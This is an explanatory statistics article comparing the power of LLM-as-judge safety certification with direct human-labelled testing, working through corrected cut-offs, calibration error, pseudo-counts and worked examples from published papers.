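# Statistical power of LLM-as-judge evaluation compared with direct testing of model safety

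## What are the two ways of testing a model, and what does statistical power mean here?

In an LLM-as-judge evaluation, one large language model (LLM) grades the outputs of another. The judge reads a prompt and response, then returns a label such as "safe" or "unsafe". Developers use judges because human labelling is slow and expensive, while a judge can label thousands of responses at little cost. Judges also make mistakes, which developers have to allow for when they base safety claims on the labels.

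A developer deciding whether a model is safe enough to release wants to know its true failure rate, R_M, which is the share of its responses that are unsafe when prompts are drawn at random from the intended use. A human labeller's judgement of whether a response is unsafe counts as the truth. Nobody can label every response the model will ever give, so the developer has to infer R_M from a sample of responses and compare it with the tolerance α, the highest failure rate it will accept.

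Good human labels are scarce. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, cite CUAD, a benchmark of 510 legal documents that law students and attorneys labelled at an estimated cost of about $2 million. They observe that specialised benchmarks now often have only tens to hundreds of examples per task. A developer with a few hundred human labels can test a model in two ways.

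In the **direct test**, people label n_M responses and the developer counts the failures, without using a judge. In the **judge-based test**, a judge labels a much larger sample of n_J responses, and these labels are the evidence about the model. The developer estimates how often the judge is wrong from a calibration set of responses that have both a human label and a judge label. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) develops the judge-based test for certifying language models, under the name "noisy hypothesis testing", and compares it with the direct test.

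Two numbers describe the judge's mistakes. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the judge flags an unsafe response as unsafe. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it flags a safe response as unsafe. "Positive" here means "unsafe". A perfect judge has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge's labels carry no information about safety.

### Hypotheses, errors and power

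Both tests set the same two hypotheses against each other:

- Null hypothesis: R_M ≥ α, the model fails too often.
- Alternative: R_M < α, the model is safe enough.

Rejecting the null hypothesis certifies the model, so the burden of proof is on the claim of safety, the reverse of much industrial practice. *Does the proportion of defectives meet requirements?*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a factory that changes how it processes wafers and then finds 26 defective ones among 200, against a historical limit of 10%. The null hypothesis is that quality has not got worse, and 13% defective in a sample of that size is not enough evidence to reject it. To pass a certification test, which would require showing that the defect rate is below 10%, the factory would have to find about 13 or fewer defective wafers among the 200.

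A test of this kind can go wrong in two ways. A type I error is the rejection of a true null hypothesis, which here means certifying an unsafe model. A type II error is the failure to reject a false one, which here means refusing to certify a model that is in fact safe enough. The developer fixes in advance the highest probability of a type I error that it will accept. This is the significance level, ζ, and 0.05 is the usual choice. (Feng and colleagues use these letters. Most statistics texts write α for the significance level, which invites confusion.)

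Power is the probability of certifying a safe model, or one minus the probability of a type II error. When two tests hold the type I error to the same ζ, they give the same protection against unsafe models, so the choice between them depends on power. A test with low power is still safe, but it wastes effort by sending safe models back for more work or more labelling. It also makes a failed certification harder to interpret, because if a safe model would fail half the time, failing is only weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

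A test's power depends on the model's true failure rate, R_M. A model that fails 1% of the time is much easier to certify against a 25% tolerance than one that fails 24% of the time. Since R_M is unknown, a developer planning a test has to assume a plausible value and calculate how likely the test would be to succeed if that value were right.

### The direct test

Let R̂_M be the share of failures among the n_M human-labelled responses. If the true rate sat exactly at the tolerance, R̂_M would scatter around α with a standard deviation of √(α(1−α)/n_M), and for a reasonably large sample its distribution would be close to a normal curve. The direct test certifies the model when R̂_M falls at or below the cut-off

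c_M = α − z·√(α(1−α)/n_M),

where z is the point that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ζ. For ζ = 0.05, z is 1.645. A model sitting exactly at the tolerance then passes about 5% of the time, and a worse model passes less often, so it is enough to control the error at the boundary.

The power follows from the same reasoning with the true rate put in place of α. If the model really fails at rate R_M, then R̂_M scatters around R_M with standard deviation √(R_M(1−R_M)/n_M), and the probability that it lands below the cut-off is

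power = Φ( [√n_M·(α − R_M) − z·√(α(1−α))] / √(R_M(1−R_M)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. Feng and colleagues derive the same expression, with a plus sign before z because their z is a negative number.

In this example, a developer tests a model whose true failure rate is 0.15, using 100 human labels, a tolerance of 0.25 and a significance level of 0.05. Apart from the true failure rate, these are the settings of the main synthetic experiment in *Noisy but Valid*, which adds 10,000 judge labels. At the tolerance, the measured failure rate has a standard deviation of √(0.25 × 0.75/100) = 0.0433, so the cut-off is 0.25 − 1.645 × 0.0433 = 0.179. At the true rate, the standard deviation is √(0.15 × 0.85/100) = 0.0357. The cut-off is 0.0288 above the true rate, or 0.81 standard deviations. Without a judge, the developer would therefore certify this model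 with probability Φ(0.81), or about 0.79, which is the baseline for a test that adds a judge.

### The normal approximation and the exact test

The number of failures is always a whole number, so the normal curve only approximates its distribution. The exact binomial test avoids this approximation. For each possible number of failures k, it computes the probability of seeing k or fewer if R_M were equal to α, and it certifies the model only if that probability is at most ζ.

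With 100 labels and a tolerance of 0.25, a borderline model has 17 or fewer failures with probability 0.038 and 18 or fewer with probability 0.063, so the exact test certifies a model only if it has at most 17 failures. The normal cut-off of 0.179 corresponds to 17.9 failures, which also allows at most 17, so the two tests apply the same rule in this example. Their actual power is the exact binomial probability that a model failing 15% of the time has at most 17 failures, which is 0.76. The formula's 0.79 is slightly too high because it treats the number of failures as if it could be fractional.

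With one more label, 101 in total, the two tests have different cut-offs. The normal cut-off rises to 18.1 failures, so a model can pass the approximate test with 18 failures, and the true probability of certifying a borderline model is 5.7%. The exact test still allows at most 17, which keeps that probability below 5%. Feng and colleagues acknowledge this kind of discrepancy in general form, stating that the type I error of the direct test equals ζ plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n_M.

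The power of an exact test can fall when the sample grows, because the achieved type I error stays below the target by an amount that varies with the sample size, as SAS explains in the documentation of its statistical software. In the example, the limit at 100 labels is 17 failures and the power is 0.76. At 102 labels the limit is still 17 and the power drops to 0.74. At 103 labels the limit rises to 18 and the power rises to 0.80. A developer who plans to use the exact test should compute the power at a few neighbouring sample sizes before choosing one.

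The accuracy of the normal approximation depends on how the standard error is calculated. Bowyer and colleagues simulated small evaluations and found that the textbook 95% confidence interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time at 100 examples. That interval uses the observed rate to calculate the standard error, so it has zero width when a model makes no mistakes. The direct test above is a score test, which uses the tolerance instead and avoids this problem. The choice affects even the running example, where a test based on the observed rate would certify the model at 18 failures out of 100, with a true type I error of 6.3%.

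Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, which is derived from the score test, or a simple Bayesian interval, and they consider the exact method too conservative. This seems right for reporting a model's accuracy. The case for the exact test is stronger in certification, which is meant to keep the risk of passing an unsafe model no higher than ζ. A method whose error rate is correct on average over many settings may still exceed ζ in the setting being tested. Krishnamoorthy and Peng, in *Some Properties of the Exact and Score Methods for Binomial Proportion*, compare the exact and score tests and tabulate the sample sizes each requires for a power of 0.80 at the 0.05 level.

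At moderate tolerances the choice changes power by a few percentage points. At low ones the approximation itself becomes doubtful. NIST gives the rule that both n·α and n·(1−α) should be at least 5. A tolerance of 25% needs only 20 labels to satisfy it, but a tolerance of 1% needs 500. (Very rare failures call for a different kind of test, in which the developer hopes to see no failure at all.)

All these calculations also assume the labelled responses are independent draws. If many prompts are variations on one theme, the model tends to fail on all of them or none, so 100 labels provide less information than 100 independent ones would. Bowyer and colleagues found that the usual correction for such clusters still gave intervals with the wrong coverage when the samples were small.

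### How power grows with the number of labels

The power formula uses the square root of the number of labels. The table gives the cut-off and power of the direct test for a tolerance of 0.25 and a significance level of 0.05, calculated with the normal approximation.

| Human labels | Cut-off | Power if R_M = 0.15 | Power if R_M = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.108 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.149 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
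| 100 | 0.179 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| 200 | 0.200 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 400 | 0.214 | >0.99 | 0.76 |

With 25 labels, the developer can certify a model only if its observed failure rate is below 11%, and a model that actually fails 15% of the time will usually show a higher rate than that. With 200 labels, the same model passes almost every time, so even an excellent judge could improve the power of the test very little.

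The model in the right-hand column fails 20% of the time, so it also meets the 25% tolerance. But a test with 100 labels certifies it only three times in ten, and even with 400 labels it has about a one in four chance of not being certified. How hard a model is to certify by hand depends mostly on how close its failure rate is to the tolerance.

NIST's *Sample sizes required* turns the power formula round to give the number of labels needed for a chosen power. In the notation of the certification test, it is

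n_M ≥ ( [z·√(α(1−α)) + z_p·√(R_M(1−R_M))] / (α − R_M) )²,

where z_p is 0.842 for a power of 0.80 and 1.282 for a power of 0.90. The running example needs 103 labels for a power of 0.80 and 137 for 0.90. NIST also passes on a recommended correction for the whole-number problem, which adds 1/(α − R_M) labels, or 10 in this case.

Because the distance to the tolerance is in the denominator and the whole expression is squared, halving that distance roughly quadruples the number of labels needed. At a true failure rate of 0.20, the number needed for a power of 0.80 rises from 103 to 441. The same arithmetic applies when showing that any bad outcome is rare enough. *How many to sample?*, a guide to monitoring animal welfare, gives sample sizes for an adverse outcome whose true rate is 5%. An inspector needs 598 observations to show with 80% power, at the 5% significance level, that the rate is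 below 7.5%, and 3,330 to show that it is below 6%.

Few developers will pay for thousands of expert labels on every version of a model. They can afford that many labels from an LLM judge, and the obvious shortcut is to use these instead of the human labels in the direct test.

### Why the judge's flag rate cannot stand in for the failure rate

The share of responses that the judge calls unsafe is the flag rate, R_J. It has two sources, unsafe responses that the judge catches and safe responses that it flags by mistake:

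R_J = R_M·TPR + (1 − R_M)·FPR.

Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the judge has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, which most people would call good. Out of 10,000 responses, 100 are unsafe, and the judge flags 95 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 safe responses. That makes 590 flags, a rate of 5.9%, which is almost six times the true failure rate. About five in six of those flags are false alarms.

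A developer who tolerates a 5% failure rate and treats the flag rate as the failure rate would reject this model, although its true failure rate is a fifth of that limit. Collecting more judge labels would not help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the flag rate, which really is 5.9%.

The error can also run in the dangerous direction. False alarms push the flag rate above the failure rate and missed failures pull it below, so the sign of the bias depends on how many safe and unsafe responses there are for the judge to get wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, locate the point at which the two effects cancel. They score correct answers instead of failures; converted to failure rates, the point is

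R_M = FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR).

The judge overstates the model's failure rate when the true rate is below this rate and understates it when the true rate is above. In their example, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so its estimate is correct only when the true failure rate is 25%.

Certification can go wrong when the crossing point lies below the tolerance. Suppose a judge misses many failures but raises few false alarms, with a TPR of 0.70 and an FPR of 0.05. Its crossing point is about 14%. A model that fails 28% of the time should not pass a tolerance of 25%, but this judge flags only 23.2% of its responses. If the developer treats 10,000 of these judge labels as human labels, the cut-off is 24.3% and the unsafe model passes more than 99% of the time, even though the intended significance level is 5%. With only 100 labels from the same judge, the unsafe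 model would pass far less often, but only because the cut-off would be much lower.

The flag rate is a linear function of the true failure rate, R_J = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·R_M, so a developer who knows TPR and FPR can calculate the flag rate that corresponds to the tolerance and use it as the cut-off. The slope, TPR − FPR, is Youden's index, the fraction of a difference in true failure rates that remains in the judge's flag rates. For the cautious judge it is 0.65, so a model whose true failure rate is 10 percentage points below the tolerance has a flag rate only 6.5 points below the corrected cut-off.

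Irwin Bross studied this problem in 1954, asking how misclassification affects the usual significance tests. One of his examples is a large mental health survey in which psychiatrists cannot examine every respondent. The investigators instead build a questionnaire scale from a subsample of known cases and classify everyone else by their score, which produces both false positives and false negatives. A judge-based test has nearly the same design, with the judge in place of the questionnaire and human labellers in place of the psychiatrists.

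The correction is usually named after Rogan and Gladen (1978), who in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* called the frequency of positive tests "a bad estimate" of how common a disease is and showed how to adjust it. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, apply the correction to rapid HIV tests among 225 pregnant women in East Africa. Twelve of the women (5.3%) tested positive, and the corrected estimate of prevalence is 2.4%. Its standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that measured the test's false positives included only 32 uninfected people.

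## How is a valid test built from a judge that makes mistakes?

The corrected cut-off for a judge-based test must be far enough below the flag rate that a borderline model would produce to allow for chance, including chance errors in the developer's estimates of TPR and FPR. Feng and colleagues describe this procedure in their Algorithm 1.

### Translating the tolerance into a flag rate

Putting the tolerance in place of R_M in the straight-line formula R_J = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·R_M gives the translated tolerance, the flag rate of a model that sits exactly at the limit:

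α' = FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.

If TPR is larger than FPR, the line slopes upwards, so R_M is at or above α exactly when R_J is at or above α'. A developer can therefore test the null hypothesis about failures by using judge labels to test the equivalent null hypothesis about flags.

Suppose the judge in the running example has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05. With a tolerance of 0.25, α' is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.275. The model under test fails 15% of the time, so its expected flag rate is 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.15 = 0.185.

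To use the known-rates test, which treats the judge's labels as the direct test treats human labels, a developer would need to know both rates exactly. With 10,000 judge labels, the test's cut-off is 0.275 − 1.645·√(0.275 × 0.725/10,000) = 0.268, and a model with a flag rate of 0.185 would pass practically every time. But the developer has to estimate the rates, using the same 100 human labels that the direct test would have used to evaluate the model.

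### The steps of the algorithm

1. Run the judge on the n_M responses that already have human labels. These are the calibration set. Among the n₁ responses that humans called unsafe, the share that the judge flags is the estimated TPR, written t̂ below. Among the n₀ that humans called safe, the share that it flags is the estimated FPR, f̂.
2. Run the judge on n_J further responses that have no human labels, and compute the flag rate R̂_J.
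3. Estimate the translated tolerance as α̂' = f̂ + (t̂ − f̂)·α.
4. Compute the cut-off

   c_J = α̂' − z·√[ α̂'(1−α̂')/n_J + α²·t̂(1−t̂)/n₁ + (1−α)²·f̂(1−f̂)/n₀ ].

5. Certify the model if R̂_J is below c_J.

The square root is the only hard part. The test compares two estimates, the flag rate and the translated tolerance. For a borderline model, both are centred on α', so their difference is centred on zero, and the margin has to match the spread of that difference.

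The translated tolerance is estimated as α̂' = α·t̂ + (1−α)·f̂, where t̂ is the estimated TPR and f̂ is the estimated FPR. Both estimates and the flag rate are shares of yes-or-no labels, and a share of n such labels has variance p(1−p)/n. The flag rate is computed from n_J labels, and its p equals α' at the boundary. The estimated TPR is computed from n₁ labels, and its variance is multiplied by α² because t̂ is multiplied by α. The estimated FPR is computed from n₀ labels, and its variance is multiplied by (1−α)² for the same reason. The three variances add if the errors are independent, so the n_J responses should not overlap with the calibration set.

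In the running example a typical set of 100 human labels contains 15 failures and 85 safe responses. With the true rates in place of the estimates, as a developer would do when planning the test, the variances are:

| Source of error | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate, from 10,000 judge labels | 0.275 × 0.725 / 10,000 | 0.000020 |
| Estimated TPR, from 15 failures | 0.25² × 0.95 × 0.05 / 15 | 0.000198 |
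| Estimated FPR, from 85 safe responses | 0.75² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 85 | 0.000314 |
| Total | | 0.000532 |

The square root of the total is 0.0231, so the cut-off is 0.275 − 1.645 × 0.0231 = 0.237. The expected flag rate of 0.185 is 0.052, or 2.27 standard deviations, below the cut-off, so the power is Φ(2.27), about 0.99. The same kind of approximation gave a power of 0.79 for the direct test.

The gain is easier to see after converting the cut-off back into a failure rate. Subtracting the FPR and dividing by Youden's index turns 0.237 into 0.208. The judge-based test therefore certifies a model with an estimated failure rate of up to 20.8%, while the direct test stops at 17.9%. (This depends on the judge. With a bad enough one, the direct test has more power.)

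The figure of 0.99 is a little too high, because 15 failures allow only a few values of the estimated TPR. Summing over every possible number of missed failures and false alarms gives a power of about 0.97, compared with 0.76 for the exact direct test. Most of the remaining risk comes from calibration sets in which the judge misses three or more of the 15 failures. This happens 3.6% of the time and often lowers the cut-off below 0.185.

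### What the theorem guarantees

Feng and colleagues prove, as their Theorem 5.1, that the type I error of this procedure is at most

ζ + O( 1/√n_J + 1/√n₁ + 1/√n₀ ).

The O stands for some constant multiple of the expression in brackets. The term comes from the Berry–Esseen inequality, which limits how far the distribution of an average can differ from a normal curve. The authors say that the result controls the type I error in finite samples and that the test holds this risk strictly at the chosen level.

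For a particular set of 100 human labels, the theorem gives no usable limit on how often an unsafe model passes. A borderline model in the running example produces about 25 failures and 75 safe responses among those labels, so the bracket is 0.01 + 0.20 + 0.12, or 0.33. The paper does not give the constant that multiplies it. If the constant were 1, the theorem would guarantee only that an unsafe model passes at most 38% of the time, and reducing the excess over ζ to one percentage point would take more than 10,000 human-labeled failures. The theorem does show that any excess over ζ disappears as all three samples grow.

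Bounds of this kind are usually pessimistic. For the running judge, with 25 failures and 75 safe responses in the calibration set, the actual chance that a borderline model passes is about 3%, so the test is more conservative here than it needs to be. This agrees with the simulations of Feng and colleagues, who held the TPR at 0.95, raised the FPR in steps from 0.05 to 0.75, and found a type I error below 5% throughout.

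If the judge never raises a false alarm but misses one failure in ten (a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0), however, a borderline model passes 12.5% of the time instead of the intended 5%, with the same tolerance and the same numbers of labels. An FPR of zero is an extreme case, but at an FPR of 1% the model still passes about 9% of the time.

### Why a high estimated TPR is dangerous

Overestimating either rate raises the translated tolerance and therefore the cut-off, which makes an unsafe model more likely to pass. The two errors have opposite effects on the safety margin. If the calibration set overstates a low FPR, f̂(1−f̂) is also too large, and the wider margin partly offsets the error. If it overstates a high TPR, t̂(1−t̂) is too small, and the narrower margin adds to the error.

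In the extreme case, an estimated TPR of exactly 1 makes the variance term zero, as if the developer knew that the judge never misses a failure. Small calibration sets often produce this estimate. A judge with a true TPR of 0.95 catches all of 15 failures with probability 0.95¹⁵, or 46%, and all of 25 failures with probability 28%.

In the running example, the FPR term is large enough to make up for the missing TPR term, but it is too small when the judge raises few false alarms. If the judge with a TPR of 0.90 happens to catch all 25 failures in the calibration set, the estimated tolerance is 0.25 instead of 0.225. The only remaining margin is the one for the 10,000 judge labels, so the cut-off is 0.243, and a borderline model with a flag rate of 0.225 passes almost every time.

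Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximation may lose precision when failures are rare or when the calibration set is extremely small, such as fewer than five labels. But the approximation is also weak in this example, which has 100 labels and a failure rate of 25%, well within the range where developers would want to use the test. Its accuracy depends on the expected number of failures that the judge misses in the calibration set, which is 2.5 here, too few for a normal curve to describe well.

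### An average over calibration sets

The proof averages over the labels that the judge could give the calibration responses, so the 5% does not apply to the particular calibration set that the developer has in hand. The theorem's wording could suggest that it does, because it begins with "Conditioned on" followed by the symbol for the human-labelled data. That symbol covers only the responses and their human labels, so the judge's labels remain random. In an appendix, Feng and colleagues say more plainly that the guarantee holds in expectation over both datasets.

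The difference is large when n_J is large. In the example with a TPR of 0.90, the error of 12.5% is an average over three kinds of calibration set:

- The judge catches all 25 failures (probability 7%), and a borderline model passes nearly always.
- The judge misses one (20%), and the model passes about a quarter of the time.
- The judge misses two or more (73%), and the model practically never passes.

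The 5% of the direct test is also an average, over the samples of responses that humans might have labelled, so averaging is not a defect in itself. It becomes a problem when a developer uses one calibration set to test ten successive versions of a model. The ten tests then share one estimate of the judge's error rates, and if that estimate is too favourable, every borderline version is likely to pass. To make the ten risks independent, the developer has to recalibrate the judge with new data for each version.

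If a developer tries five judges or prompts on the calibration set and keeps the one that looks best, its estimated TPR is probably too high, because the choice favours judges that scored well by chance. Feng and colleagues therefore ask developers to select the judge on a separate validation set. If that is impossible, they require a standard correction such as Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of candidates. For five judges this means testing at 0.01. In the running example, the cut-off falls from 0.237 to 0.221 and the power from 0.99 to 0.94, so the correction reduces power only slightly when the judge is good.

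### Adding pseudo-counts

Lee and colleagues use a simple repair for estimates of exactly 0 or 1, which they take from a 2014 paper by Lang and Reiczigel on disease prevalence. Before computing anything, the developer adds two imaginary responses to each group in the calibration set, one that the judge flagged and one that it did not:

adjusted TPR = (failures caught + 1) / (n₁ + 2)

adjusted FPR = (false alarms + 1) / (n₀ + 2)

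The enlarged counts n₁ + 2 and n₀ + 2 also replace n₁ and n₀ in the variance terms. A judge that catches 15 out of 15 failures then has an estimated TPR of 16/17, or 0.94, and the corresponding variance is 0.000204 instead of the zero it would be without the repair. The true TPR of 0.95 would give a similar variance, 0.000198.

Lee and colleagues build a confidence interval for a model's failure rate, which a developer can use as a test by certifying the model when the upper end is below the tolerance. (A test at ζ = 0.05 corresponds to a two-sided 90% interval, because it uses only the upper end.) Their variance has the same three sources, but they weight the calibration errors by the estimated failure rate instead of the tolerance, and divide the total by the square of Youden's index to convert flags into failures. They also shift the centre of the interval slightly. Finally, they add pseudo-counts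 to the flag rate, but this makes no practical difference with thousands of judge labels.

In the paper's simulations, a 95% interval built from 200 calibration labels, split equally between right and wrong answers, covered the true accuracy close to 95% of the time over 10,000 repetitions. This supports the interval but does little to test the repair, because a judge with error rates of 10% and 30% almost never looks perfect on 100 labels from each group.

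The example where the original test failed is a harder case. Using the adjusted rates and counts in the cut-off of Feng and colleagues lowers the error for the judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0 from 12.5% to about 5%, even though the repair also raises the estimated FPR from 0 to 1/77, which by itself raises the cut-off. In the running example, the repair lowers the power only from 0.97 to 0.96. That small loss is worthwhile for a test meant to keep unsafe models out, and a developer with fewer than a few dozen labelled failures has little reason to omit the repair. There is no proof that the repair keeps the error below ζ, though, so the developer should still calculate or simulate the error at the boundary for plausible values of TPR and FPR.

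### Four cases in which the two tests disagree

Feng and colleagues also work through four single runs, each with 25 human labels, in which the direct test and the judge-based test reach opposite conclusions. The model under test is Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small language model from Alibaba, which classifies tweets as hate speech or not. A wrong classification counts as a failure. The judge, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, flags a tweet when it disagrees with the model's classification. The model is wrong on 41% of the whole dataset, so it should fail at a tolerance of 0.3 and pass at a tolerance of 0.6.

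The last two columns of the table give the distance between the flag rate and the translated tolerance, measured in standard errors. The judge-based test certifies the classifier when this number is below −1.645.

| Outcome | α | Failures in 25 labels | Failures caught | False alarms | α̂' | Flag rate | Distance, n_J = 25 | Distance, n_J = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, only the judge-based test certifies | 0.3 | 8 | 8 of 8 | 9 of 17 | 0.671 | 0.447 | −1.77 | −2.63 |
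| Unsafe, only the direct test certifies | 0.3 | 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 22 | 0.300 | 0.437 | +1.49 | +29.9 |
| Safe, only the direct test certifies | 0.6 | 6 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 19 | 0.563 | 0.435 | −0.92 | −1.32 |
| Safe, only the judge-based test certifies | 0.6 | 12 | 12 of 12 | 1 of 13 | 0.631 | 0.438 | −1.91 | −6.44 |

There are two columns of distances because the printed standard errors appear to be wrong. They match the formula in Algorithm 1 only if the judge labelled 25 responses, which would defeat the purpose of using a judge. The flag rates cannot come from a sample of that size, since none of them is a multiple of 1/25. The calculation probably used the number of human labels instead of the number of judge labels. With 10,000 judge labels, the distances change considerably, but all four decisions stay the same.

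Feng and colleagues attribute the false certification in the top row to sarcasm and to systematic blindness in the judge, but the judge caught all eight failures in this calibration set. The false certification came from its false alarms. It wrongly flagged nine of the 17 non-failures, and this estimated FPR of 0.53 raises the translated tolerance to 0.671, far above any rate the classifier was likely to reach.

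A developer could have noticed the problem from the judge's flag rate. A judge with an FPR of 0.53 would flag 53% of the tweets even if the classifier never made a mistake, but this judge flagged only 44.7%. Converting that flag rate to a failure rate gives an estimate of −17.5%. The negative estimate shows that the calibration set is too small to support a certificate, and the sensible response is to label more tweets. It does not prove that anything is wrong with the judge, because an FPR estimated from only 17 correct classifications can produce a negative value by chance. Pseudo-counts would not have helped, because the distance would still be −2.25 and the classifier would still pass.

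In the second row, the human labels were misleading. A classifier that is wrong 41% of the time has less than a 0.2% chance of making three or fewer mistakes in 25, and the direct test could not detect such a draw. The judge-based test gave the right answer, but its distance of 29.9 standard errors is not a good reason for confidence. Because the judge made no mistakes on the calibration set, both calibration terms are zero and the standard error reflects only the 10,000 judge labels.

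The safe classifier in the third row failed the judge-based test because the judge missed one of six failures. That miss lowers the estimated TPR to 0.83, and with 10,000 judge labels, uncertainty about the TPR makes up almost 90% of the variance. The bottom row shows the case the method is designed for, where 12 mistakes in 25 are too close to the 60% tolerance for the direct test to distinguish, but the larger judge-labelled sample makes the difference detectable. All four runs were chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs.

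## When does the judge-based test have more power than the direct test?

Using a judge is a trade. The difference that the developer has to detect shrinks, but with thousands of cheap labels almost the only noise left is that of the calibration set. Feng and colleagues work out when the trade pays. Their Theorem 5.4 states that, for large n_J and n_M, the judge-based test has more power than the direct test if and only if

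(TPR − FPR)² > [ α²·TPR(1−TPR)/R_M + (1−α)²·FPR(1−FPR)/(1−R_M) ] / [ R_M(1−R_M) ].

The left side is the square of Youden's index. On the right, the numerator is the noise from estimating the judge's error rates, and the denominator is the noise in a sample of human labels.

### Deriving the condition

The power of either test depends on its signal-to-noise ratio, which is the distance between the tested model and a borderline one divided by the standard error of the measurement.

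In the direct test, the signal is α − R_M and the noise is √(R_M(1−R_M)/n_M).

In the judge-based test, the signal is the translated tolerance minus the tested model's flag rate. Both come from the same straight-line formula, so the FPR cancels:

α' − R_J = (TPR − FPR)·(α − R_M).

For the noise, suppose that judge labels are unlimited, so that the flag rate has no error of its own. The errors in the estimated TPR and FPR remain. About R_M·n_M of the human labels are failures and about (1−R_M)·n_M are safe responses, which makes the variance

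[ α²·TPR(1−TPR)/R_M + (1−α)²·FPR(1−FPR)/(1−R_M) ] / n_M.

Both tests then have a power of Φ(signal/noise − z). Since z is the same for both, the test with the higher signal-to-noise ratio has more power. When we compare the two ratios, the distance α − R_M cancels because it appears in both signals, and n_M cancels because it appears in both noise terms. Squaring the remaining inequality gives the theorem.

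Because n_M cancels, extra human labels favour neither test in the limit. They make the calibration and the direct count more precise at the same rate. The significance level also drops out of the formula, although it still has some influence in samples of ordinary size. The tolerance remains and weights the judge's two kinds of error.

In this proof, Feng and colleagues simplify the direct test by calculating its safety margin from the true failure rate instead of the tolerance, which the test itself uses. The difference disappears as the sample grows, but it is noticeable with 100 labels.

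### A good judge and a poor one

In the running example (α = 0.25, R_M = 0.15, 100 human labels), the judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 has a left side of 0.90², or 0.81. The right side is

(0.0625 × 0.0475/0.15 + 0.5625 × 0.0475/0.85) / 0.1275 = 0.40.

The judge passes easily, but a judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 fails, because the left side of the inequality is only 0.36 and the right side rises to 1.35.

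The table shows where the difference comes from. The powers are calculated with 10,000 judge labels and the margins that the tests really use.

| Test | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct test | 0.100 | 0.036 | 2.80 | 0.79 |
| Judge with TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05 | 0.090 | 0.023 | 3.98 | 0.99 |
| Judge with TPR 0.80, FPR 0.20 | 0.060 | 0.042 | 1.44 | 0.42 |

The good judge reduces the signal by 10% and the noise by more than a third. The poor judge reduces the signal by 40%, and its noise is higher than in the human sample.

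For the poor judge, the translated tolerance is 0.35 and the cut-off is 0.281. The model's expected flag rate is 0.29, which is above the cut-off. It therefore fails certification more often than it passes, even though its failure rate is 10 percentage points below the tolerance. Converted back into failure rates, the judge-based test certifies only models with an estimated failure rate below 13.5%, while the direct test's limit is 17.9%. A developer who uses 100 expert labels to calibrate this judge gets about half the power that the direct test would have with the same labels.

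### How good the judge has to be

If a judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, that accuracy must exceed a threshold for the judge-based test to have more power than the direct test. In the running example, the threshold is 91.2%.

Most judges are better at catching failures than at avoiding false alarms, or the reverse. On a plot with FPR on one axis and TPR on the other, Feng and colleagues draw the boundary between judges that give the test more power than direct testing and judges that don't. In the running example, a judge that never raises a false alarm needs a TPR above 0.77, and a judge that catches every failure needs an FPR below 0.16. A higher TPR can make up for a higher FPR only below that limit.

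They also prove how power moves within the plane, again assuming unlimited judge labels. Power rises with the TPR provided that the TPR is above one half, and it falls as the FPR rises provided that the FPR is below one half. These provisos are sufficient conditions, and the algebra shows that neither is needed. Write a for α²/n₁ and b for (1−α)²/n₀. The effect of a higher TPR on power then has the same sign as

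a·[TPR(1−FPR) + FPR(1−TPR)]/2 + b·FPR(1−FPR),

which is never negative. The matching expression for the FPR swaps a with b and replaces the last product with TPR(1−TPR), and it is never negative either, so a higher FPR always costs power. As long as the TPR exceeds the FPR, a developer who improves either rate without worsening the other gains power, however weak the judge was to begin with.

In simulations by Feng and colleagues with a fixed TPR of 0.95, power also falls each time the FPR rises. They describe the judge-based test as matching or trailing the direct test at an FPR of 0.50. For a model that fails 15% of the time, the two tests have equal power at a much lower FPR, about 0.15. The power formula gives the judge-based test a power of 0.99 at an FPR of 0.05, 0.57 at 0.25, 0.27 at 0.50 and 0.13 at 0.75, compared with 0.79 for the direct test. A judge that catches 95% of failures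 but wrongly flags one safe response in five can therefore give a less powerful test than 100 human labels.

### Where the theorem misleads at 100 labels

In the running example, a judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 fails the condition, because the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.76. But the judge-based test has a power of 0.82, slightly more than the direct test's 0.79. Summing over the possible calibration results for a set with 15 failures also gives about 0.82, compared with 0.76 for the exact direct test, so the normal approximation does not explain why the judge-based test has more power despite failing the condition.

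The 91.2% accuracy that a balanced judge needs comes from the simplified margin in the proof, which puts the direct test's power at 0.88. A developer would get roughly the same power by calculating the margin from the observed failure rate, but that version of the test certifies too many borderline models. Against the direct test with its proper margin, a balanced judge needs an accuracy of 89.3%.

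With 200 human labels, the order reverses, and the direct test has a power of 0.98 compared with 0.97 for the test that uses the 90% judge. This agrees with the theorem, which holds for large samples, but with samples that large, both tests will certify this model almost every time. A developer whose judge is close to the boundary should calculate both tests' power for the planned sample sizes instead of relying on the inequality.

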